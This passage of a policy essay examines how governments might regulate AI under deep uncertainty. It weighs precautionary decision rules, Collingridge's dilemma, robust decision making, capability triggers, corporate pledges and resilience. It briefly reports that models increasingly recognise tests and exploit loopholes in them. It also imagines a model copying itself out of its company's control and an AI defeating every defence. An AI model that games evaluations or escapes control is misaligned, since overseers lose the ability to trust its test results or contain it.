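The table assumes that delay can never lead to catastrophe. Suppose there is a third possibility, an engineered pandemic that only the new AI system could stop. If it happens, free deployment yields +100 and delay yields −1,000. The worst outcome of both options is now −1,000, so maximin no longer decides between them. The choice would depend on tiny differences between two imagined disasters, since the government would delay if the pandemic counted as −999 and deploy if the pandemic counted as −1,001.

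Other rules that do without evidence about probabilities now reverse their verdicts. One is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Another, which Farber recommends, is to score each option by its best and worst outcomes:

score = α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff.

Here α measures pessimism, from 0 to 1. The table uses α = 0.5.

| Rule | Without the pandemic | With the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
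| Maximin | Delay (−50 against −1,000) | Tie (both −1,000) |
| Minimax regret | Delay (40 against 950) | Deploy (950 against 1,100) |
| Equal probabilities | Delay (5 against −450) | Deploy (−267 against −330) |
| Farber's score, α = 0.5 | Delay (5 against −450) | Deploy (−450 against −470) |

The only difference between the two columns is that the government has added another possibility to its list, with no new information about the AI system and no evidence that the possibility is likely. Under Farber's rule, it now deploys the system at every level of pessimism below α = 1, where the options tie. Someone could reverse the verdicts again by imagining another way for deployment to go wrong.

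If q is the probability of the pandemic, delay has the better expected payoff when

p > 4% + 1.07q, approximately.

If the pandemic has a 1% chance of happening, delay is justified only if the AI system is at least 5.1% likely to be dangerous. If the pandemic has a 10% chance, that threshold rises to about 15%. The government therefore has to judge which danger is more probable, although a rough judgment may be enough.

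Dominitz and Manski try to supply one without using probabilities. They give every possible state a weight from 0 to 1 for how seriously to take it, and the weights needn't add up to 1. Maximin still fails when payoffs are multiplied by these weights. If all the payoffs are positive, a state that the decision-maker considers impossible has a weight of 0, so its weighted payoff of 0 becomes the worst case. Weighting the regrets works better. In the pandemic example, the government would delay only if it gave the AI system's danger at least 1.16 times as much weight as the pandemic.

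They also include a catch-all state for possibilities that nobody has thought of. They quote the economists Grant and Quiggin, who argue that precaution is justified when one option is well understood, the other could bring many surprises, and most surprises are unpleasant. A new AI system may well bring more surprises than an existing one. But delay also leads to an unfamiliar situation if rival countries or criminals keep developing AI in the meantime, so it isn't obviously the well-understood option.

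### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve precaution for actions that risk ruin, meaning an irrecoverable loss such as human extinction. They would forbid such an action unless scientists were nearly certain it was safe, but they apply this rule only to harms that could spread through a whole system.

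One argument for precaution is that small risks add up. A risk of 1 in 10,000 looks acceptable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. If every new AI model carried that risk, releasing models indefinitely would almost certainly end in disaster. However, this assumes that the risk doesn't keep shrinking. If each model were half as risky as the one before, the total risk would never exceed 0.02%, no matter how many were released. The argument is therefore much stronger against repeating a risk without reducing it than against taking it once.

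Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any chance of it, however small, would then outweigh every finite benefit. The problem is that this makes a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as unacceptable as a 50% chance. If two options both carry some chance of extinction, both have infinite expected harm, and the calculation can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That may be a reason to trust nature more than new technology, but it doesn't help anyone choose between building AI quickly and building it slowly, because neither has a long record.

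Their best argument here is that distrust of forecasts should make people more cautious. Suppose a technology's expected payoff is +2, any payoff below −6 means ruin, and the possible payoffs follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 2, ruin is four standard deviations away and has a probability of about 0.003%. If people trust the forecast less and double the standard deviation to 4, ruin is only two standard deviations away and its probability rises to 2.3%, about 700 times as high. So the unreliability of models of a danger is not a reason to ignore it.

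People who regard an AI catastrophe as the default outcome can't use the argument that deep uncertainty justifies precaution, because greater uncertainty would make catastrophe less likely than they forecast. The argument also applies to every option with uncertain effects, including delay.

Taleb and colleagues would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed, but would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power because its accidents stay mostly local. Sunstein thinks modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples for maximin, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies. By Taleb and colleagues' test of how far harm can spread, an AI system that might cause harm everywhere by copying itself across the internet would need much more caution than a chatbot that harms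 its users with bad legal advice.

### When values cannot be compared

Assigning numbers such as +100 and −1,000 to outcomes requires measuring them all on one scale. People may have no agreed way to compare, say, millions of cured patients with a loss of human control over society. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Some defenders of the precautionary principle think it is most useful in these cases, because people can't weigh harms against benefits.

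The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precaution, once stated precisely, contradicts other reasonable principles. Critics replied that his proofs assumed that values are comparable. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradictions remain without that assumption, even if some events can't be ranked by likelihood. He assumes only that a person can say which options in any set are acceptable.

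In one version of the principle, two options are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose each has a 2% chance of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would probably be the collapse of governments under the first option and extinction under the second. Almost anyone would insist on the first, which contradicts the principle. A defender can avoid this contradiction by letting people consider other differences between the options when the chances of catastrophe are equal.

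A weaker version of the principle is harder to give up. It applies when each of two options could lead to one catastrophe, the two catastrophes are about equally bad, and neither has a negligible chance. The principle then rules out an option that is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to catastrophe. Stewart shows that this conflicts with the modest claim that the benefits could make the more dangerous option acceptable in at least one such case. The proof is short because the principle rules out that option in every such case. Strict believers in precaution can reject the modest claim, but they must then refuse to raise the risk of catastrophe from, say, 1% to 3% for any benefit. They can't avoid this by pointing out that the values are incommensurable.

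Stewart suggests a two-step rule that leaves room for both trade-offs and caution. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best under at least one combination of a probability the evidence allows and a way of valuing the outcomes that their values allow. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

We can try this on the original table by adding a third option, a permanent ban that yields −40 whether the system is safe or dangerous. Under plain maximin the government would choose the ban, because −40 is better than delay's worst payoff of −50. Now suppose the evidence puts the chance of danger between 0.25% and 12%. The ban is never best in that range, so it is eliminated. Deployment is best below about 4% and delay is best above it, so both remain. At 12%, where both do worst, deployment has an expected payoff of −32 and delay has one of about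 47, so the government delays.

If the evidence ruled nothing out, the ban would pass the first step, because it is the best option when danger is more than 91% likely, and it would then be chosen in the second. Even a rough upper limit on the risk can therefore change the answer from a permanent ban to a delay.

Some philosophers reverse the order, first ruling out options that risk catastrophe and then weighing the benefits of the rest. Stewart doesn't claim to settle which order is right. Strict believers in precaution will probably prefer to rule out catastrophe first, but they would again be unable to choose if every option carried some risk of it.

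### From cognitive limits to precaution

Officials can correct a forecast for a known error, so they still have a probability to act on. This weakens the argument from cognitive limits, in which people's errors about AI are a reason for caution. In the table, correcting a forecast of danger from 3% to 6% would be enough to justify delay by expected payoff, without a precautionary rule.

Correcting for forecasters' past errors needn't favour caution. Forecasters have underestimated AI's benchmark scores, and faster progress could bring both dangers and benefits sooner. Those underestimates don't show whether forecasters have also underestimated the chance that AI will be dangerous. Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI too, as when some programmers and economists expected it to speed up work that it slowed down. If people's errors about AI had no consistent direction, the errors alone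 would not favour precaution over any other policy.

Regulators have the same cognitive limits as everyone else. The payoffs for delay in the table, +60 and −50, are forecasts of what a regulation would do. Officials may misjudge how companies, rival countries and criminals will respond to a law. Regulation can also create new risks, a standard objection to precaution that Farber discusses. If cognitive limits made every forecast worthless, nobody could know that a precaution would reduce the danger.

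Farber also reports that scholars have used human error to argue both for and against the principle. Sunstein suspects that precaution often seems to give clear advice only because people focus on a frightening outcome and neglect its probability. The legal scholar David Dana replies that the principle helps correct flaws in how people handle information about probabilities. Both may be right in different cases. Someone who has just seen a film about killer robots may exaggerate the risk of AI, while an official who has never thought about it may ignore it entirely.

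One response to cognitive limits is to make forecasts more pessimistic. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed giving gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this would distort people's beliefs over time. Defenders answer that regulators, unlike scientists, are mainly trying to prevent harm, and can reasonably act on protective beliefs even if they are less likely to be true. But officials can be just as protective by keeping the forecast unbiased and acting at a lower probability of harm. That also keeps the forecast useful for other decisions and allows others to check it.

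### Why unequal harms still matter

A case for caution can survive these objections because it doesn't depend on the claim that people can't forecast AI. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that the precautionary principle has a better foundation in risk-avoidance than in dislike of unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known exactly. For example, someone might value an option with two outcomes as

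worst payoff + (chance of the better payoff)² × (better payoff − worst payoff).

Removing the square gives the ordinary expected payoff, by which delay becomes better when the probability of danger reaches about 4%. The square lowers that threshold to about 2%. Someone with this attitude is more cautious than a person who maximises the expected payoff, but still responds to evidence and would not delay at a probability of one in a million.

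Uncertainty can also be lopsided. Farber gives the example of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where turning the volume down slightly makes little difference but turning it up slightly may cause a shriek. In a simple model, if a share f of the output returns as new input, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the original. When f is 0.9, the total is 10 times the original, but it would be about 7 times if f were 0.05 lower and 20 times if f were 0.05 higher. AI that speeds up AI research is also a feedback process. If its dangers grow with its speed, an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other, and someone who plans only for the central estimate will be underprepared on average.

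Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. A government that delays an AI system for a year can usually allow it later, when it may know more, but nobody can undo an extinction. Delay keeps both choices open, though in the original table it loses 40 points if the system is safe. Waiting for experts to agree before taking any precaution does not protect against irreversible mistakes because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, the experts may disagree until events settle the question.

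Delay isn't always reversible, though. Patients who die before a treatment arrives don't benefit when the government lifts the restriction, and a careful developer that stops work may permanently lose its lead to a careless one. The case for caution is strongest for measures that would prevent an irreversible harm and that a government could later withdraw without much loss.

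## Which policies work when forecasts may be wrong?

A government can usually steer a technology most easily while it is new, but that is also when officials know least about its effects. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, made this problem famous in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). Once the harm is plain, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it resist change.

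Good forecasts would solve Collingridge's dilemma, because officials could act early on what they knew was coming, but Collingridge looked for answers that don't depend on them. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with those answers. Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistake its control cost. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure all raise it. His examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

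By this standard, some forms of AI are much easier to control than others. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it.

Collingridge also described how acting on a forecast can hide its error. Energy planners who feared shortages built enough power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand. Consumers then used the extra supply, so the forecast seemed right. The same could happen with AI data centres, on which companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

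### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related problem called the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Officials who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

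Collingridge expected a technology's effects to become clear with time. This is less certain for AI, because developers may replace a system before researchers have finished studying it. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April 2026, METR's longest 80% time horizon was an hour and a half, though the two figures may measure slightly different things. Safety tests have also become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that waits a year could therefore learn little.

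A government could learn more by requiring companies to share what they know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up systems for developers of the most advanced models to report this information. The reports are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but they prevent harm only if someone acts on them.

Whether to wait depends on how informative the new evidence will be. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares the expected harm of wrongly blocking a technology with that of wrongly allowing it. The regulator should decide at once if one is much larger than the other, and wait and monitor if they are closer. If the evidence can't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, waiting doesn't help, and the regulator should avoid the worse mistake.

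In the earlier choice between deploying an AI system and delaying it, the government did better to delay if the probability of danger was above about 4%. If a free test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, the government should follow the result when the probability beforehand was between about 0.5% and 27%. If the probability was lower, it should deploy even after a warning, and if it was higher, it should delay even after a clean result. With a test that flags 60% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones, the range shrinks to between about 3% and 6%. AI systems that recognise tests make them less accurate, which weakens the case for waiting for the results.

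Kaivanto also discusses regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. A mistake then does little harm, and both sides learn from it. Sandboxes suit a medical chatbot in three hospitals better than a general-purpose model whose harms could spread beyond the trial.

### Testing policies in many futures

Officials can also compare policies without first agreeing on a forecast. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a way of using computers to make better decisions under deep uncertainty instead of better predictions. In outline, it works like this:

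1. List the possible policies and the results that matter.
2. Run each policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without deciding how likely each future is.
3. Find out what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Revise the policy to remove that weakness, and test it again.

Analysts ordinarily start with a forecast and look for the policy that suits it best. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that under deep uncertainty this leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfident plans that fail when the forecast is wrong. With robust decision making, people who disagree about the future can still agree on which futures would make a policy fail. They then only need to argue about whether those futures are plausible enough to matter.

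The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves took this approach to self-driving cars, which rely on AI. They asked whether governments should allow the cars on the road once they are slightly safer than human drivers or wait until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that they modeled American road deaths in 500 possible futures, which varied in factors such as how quickly people bought the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Early release saved more lives than waiting in most of the futures in the short run, and in all of them in the long run.

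In one comparison, driverless cars would save 1.1 million lives by 2070 if people could buy them in 2020, at 10% safer than the average driver. They would save 580,000 if regulators held them back until 2040, once they were nearly perfect. Consumers couldn't buy a driverless car in 2020, but the argument for early release depends less on that date than on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road.

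Kalra thought the best time to release the cars was probably somewhere between the two policies. If governments released them as soon as they beat the average driver, a public backlash after a crash might halt the whole industry. There was also no accepted way to tell whether a car had become 10% safer. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says this did not influence the research.

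The result doesn't carry over directly to more powerful AI. A car crash kills a few people, and engineers can learn from it, so none of the futures included an irrecoverable mistake. If some had, early release might not have done better in all of them. A policy is robust only across the futures someone thought to include. The imagined pandemic exposed the same weakness in other rules for choosing without probabilities. Robust decision making at least shows which assumption would change the choice.

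There seem to be few such studies of AI policy as a whole. The forum post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* says its writer had not seen any computer modelling of this kind. Some groups use written scenarios instead. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends describing a future in detail and checking whether a proposed policy would help. For example, a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause might prevent some risky releases, but it can't deter them from causing a catastrophe that would leave nobody to enforce it.

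Researchers have also tested policies in role-playing exercises. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers during a wave of cyberattacks. The attackers were criminals using a fictional AI model, over which the ministers had some control because the government had backed it. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safety restrictions, and the ministers lost that control. A test limited to the first round would have missed the policy's main weakness.

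### Four approaches to AI policy

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. The main proposals for governing AI depend on different assumptions about which of these will happen.

| Approach | Works best if | Works badly if |
|---|---|---|
| Slow development | Safeguards need more time and rivals also slow down | Rivals carry on, or the delay costs more than it prevents |
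| Act when AI reaches a measured ability | Tests detect danger well in advance | AI improves faster than people can respond |
| Build resilience | Society can recover from the first serious harms | The first serious harm is irreversible |
| Regulate known harms | Harms start small and are easy to see | Harms are sudden, or visible only after people depend on AI |

### Slowing development

In 2026 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and an essay by Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing AI development. Amodei's essay, published in September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others.

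Slowing development helps even if nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, because it gives every other safeguard more time. If the time horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow about 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold, so a law that took a year to pass would be much less out of date when it came into force.

Companies and countries would have to slow down together, though, and uncertainty makes that harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players shared the cost of preventing a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much warming would trigger it, they stopped contributing enough, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Deep uncertainty about AI may therefore strengthen the argument for slowing down while making an agreement to do so less likely.

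The US administration opposes slowing AI development but accepts some safeguards. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and that leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with him to police themselves, with internal controls and outside auditors.

Other opponents of precaution point to the harm it can do. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that precaution can distort regulators' priorities, serve as a pretext for protectionism and stifle innovation. Kaivanto quotes the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which argues that speculative harms should not hold back concrete benefits. Strict rules might also drive AI companies abroad.

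These losses could be large, but they are forecasts too. The benefits a powerful AI system would bring in ten years are no more concrete today than the harms it would do. Competition between countries also doesn't always count against safety measures. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country needs resilience and risk management to compete.

### Rules triggered by capabilities

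A capability trigger is a promise by a company or government to act when AI systems reach a stated level of ability. For example, a company might promise stronger security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Most of these measures are voluntary.

Policymakers can avoid the need to forecast a date by using triggers, which are rules that take effect once AI can do something dangerous. Triggers work equally well whether that happens in 2027 or 2040, and they impose little burden until then. They have also led companies to act on inconclusive evidence. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had dangerous capabilities.

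But triggers still depend on a forecast, because a response takes time. Officials have to confirm the test results, agree on a rule and give companies time to comply. If the whole process takes L months and the time horizon doubles every d months, then

growth before the rule takes effect = 2^(L/d).

| Time needed to respond | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
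|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This figure is invented, since nobody knows what the real threshold is or whether it can be expressed as a time horizon. If the rule takes effect 12 months after it is triggered, officials need to set the trigger at 20 hours for a horizon that doubles every four months, but at about 49 hours for one that doubles every seven.

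If policymakers set the trigger at 20 hours and growth turns out to be slow, the rule takes effect nine months too early and imposes unnecessary restrictions during that time. If they set it at 49 hours and growth is fast, the rule takes effect too late, leaving about five months of danger. Even the lower trigger may be too high if AI starts to speed up its own development. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

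Responding faster helps more than forecasting better. With a 12-month delay, the two growth rates lead to horizons that differ by a factor of 2.4, but with a three-month delay the factor is only 1.25. Governments could shorten the delay by passing a law in advance that takes effect when AI crosses the threshold.

Officials also have to know when a model has passed a trigger. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so they couldn't have known whether it had passed either one. Companies' own triggers usually concern particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Harm can accumulate unnoticed if a trigger isn't sensitive enough, but a trigger that is too sensitive produces false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms make people take the trigger less seriously and press for looser standards.

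Triggers written for one danger at a time can also miss combinations. Mengesha imagines a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory, and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. The companies' frameworks contain no instructions for such cases.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, when, and with what resources. The authority running the registry could then spot gaps and incompatible plans before a crisis. Nuclear safety and public health already have arrangements for coordinating a response, but these arrangements took decades to develop. Nobody has tested the registry, and companies may resist it because vague plans leave them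 freer to bargain and change course.

### Do companies keep their commitments?

A trigger is useful only if someone acts on it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

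A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the pause may leave the world less safe. But if every company will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners and the pledge would have been most valuable.

One company's decision doesn't show that all such commitments are worthless. Anthropic had kept its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a condition of releasing the model, though this was a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development. But the change shows that if nobody else can enforce a promise, a company can drop it when keeping it would require a large sacrifice. Better forecasts wouldn't have solved this problem, because Anthropic's new condition concerns competitors, not the accuracy of its predictions. Amodei's later call for the whole industry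 to coordinate its pace addresses the problem more directly than another promise by a single company would.

Mengesha suggests making companies post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. Losing the bond would have to cost a company more than pausing would. The largest AI company had annualised revenue of about $65 billion in September 2026, or more than $5 billion a month, so losing a few million dollars would make little difference.

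### Building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued against basing policy on probabilities of extinction, centre their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, but recommend policies that would also help if this forecast is wrong. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

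Many measures that build resilience are useful however AI develops. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is safer from attacks by people as well as by AI. The *International AI Safety Report* lists resilience measures such as stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. Officials can justify these measures without predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

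Resilience also matters because prevention will sometimes fail. Even safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous incidents will probably let through at least one out of 100.

Nobody can recover from extinction, and Mengesha wants much more work on resilience but accepts that prevention is the better investment against that risk. Preparing for smaller disasters may reduce extinction risk indirectly, for example if better disease surveillance stops an engineered virus early. But if an AI system could defeat every defence at once, resilience would not be enough.

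Companies also have little reason to pay for resilience, because a company that invests in spare capacity or delays a product bears the cost while everyone shares the benefits. Governments would probably have to fund much of the work or require companies to do it.

### Regulating harms as they appear

Officials could also regulate particular uses of AI, rather than AI in general, once they know what harm those uses do. AEI favours this approach, arguing that it would be more effective than the European Union's AI Act, which sorts applications by their expected risk before companies sell them. It says the Act derives from methods designed for an older kind of AI and is poorly suited to large language models.

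Acting against harms that are already happening requires the least forecasting. There is already good evidence that criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, so a government can act against these without knowing what AI will do in 2030. It can also see whether the rules work and change them if they don't. However, researchers lack systematic data on how common or severe such harms are.

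The drawback is Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose a harm takes a year to become clear and a law takes another year to come into force. At the two growth rates considered above, the time horizon will have grown 64-fold or about 11-fold by then. The law may apply to systems that people no longer use, or to uses that many businesses depend on.

The delay matters less when a harm can be remedied. Courts can order compensation for a chatbot's bad legal advice, and the company can fix the chatbot. Regulators can't undo the release of an open-weight model that helps people make biological weapons, so they would have to act before anyone used it to cause harm.
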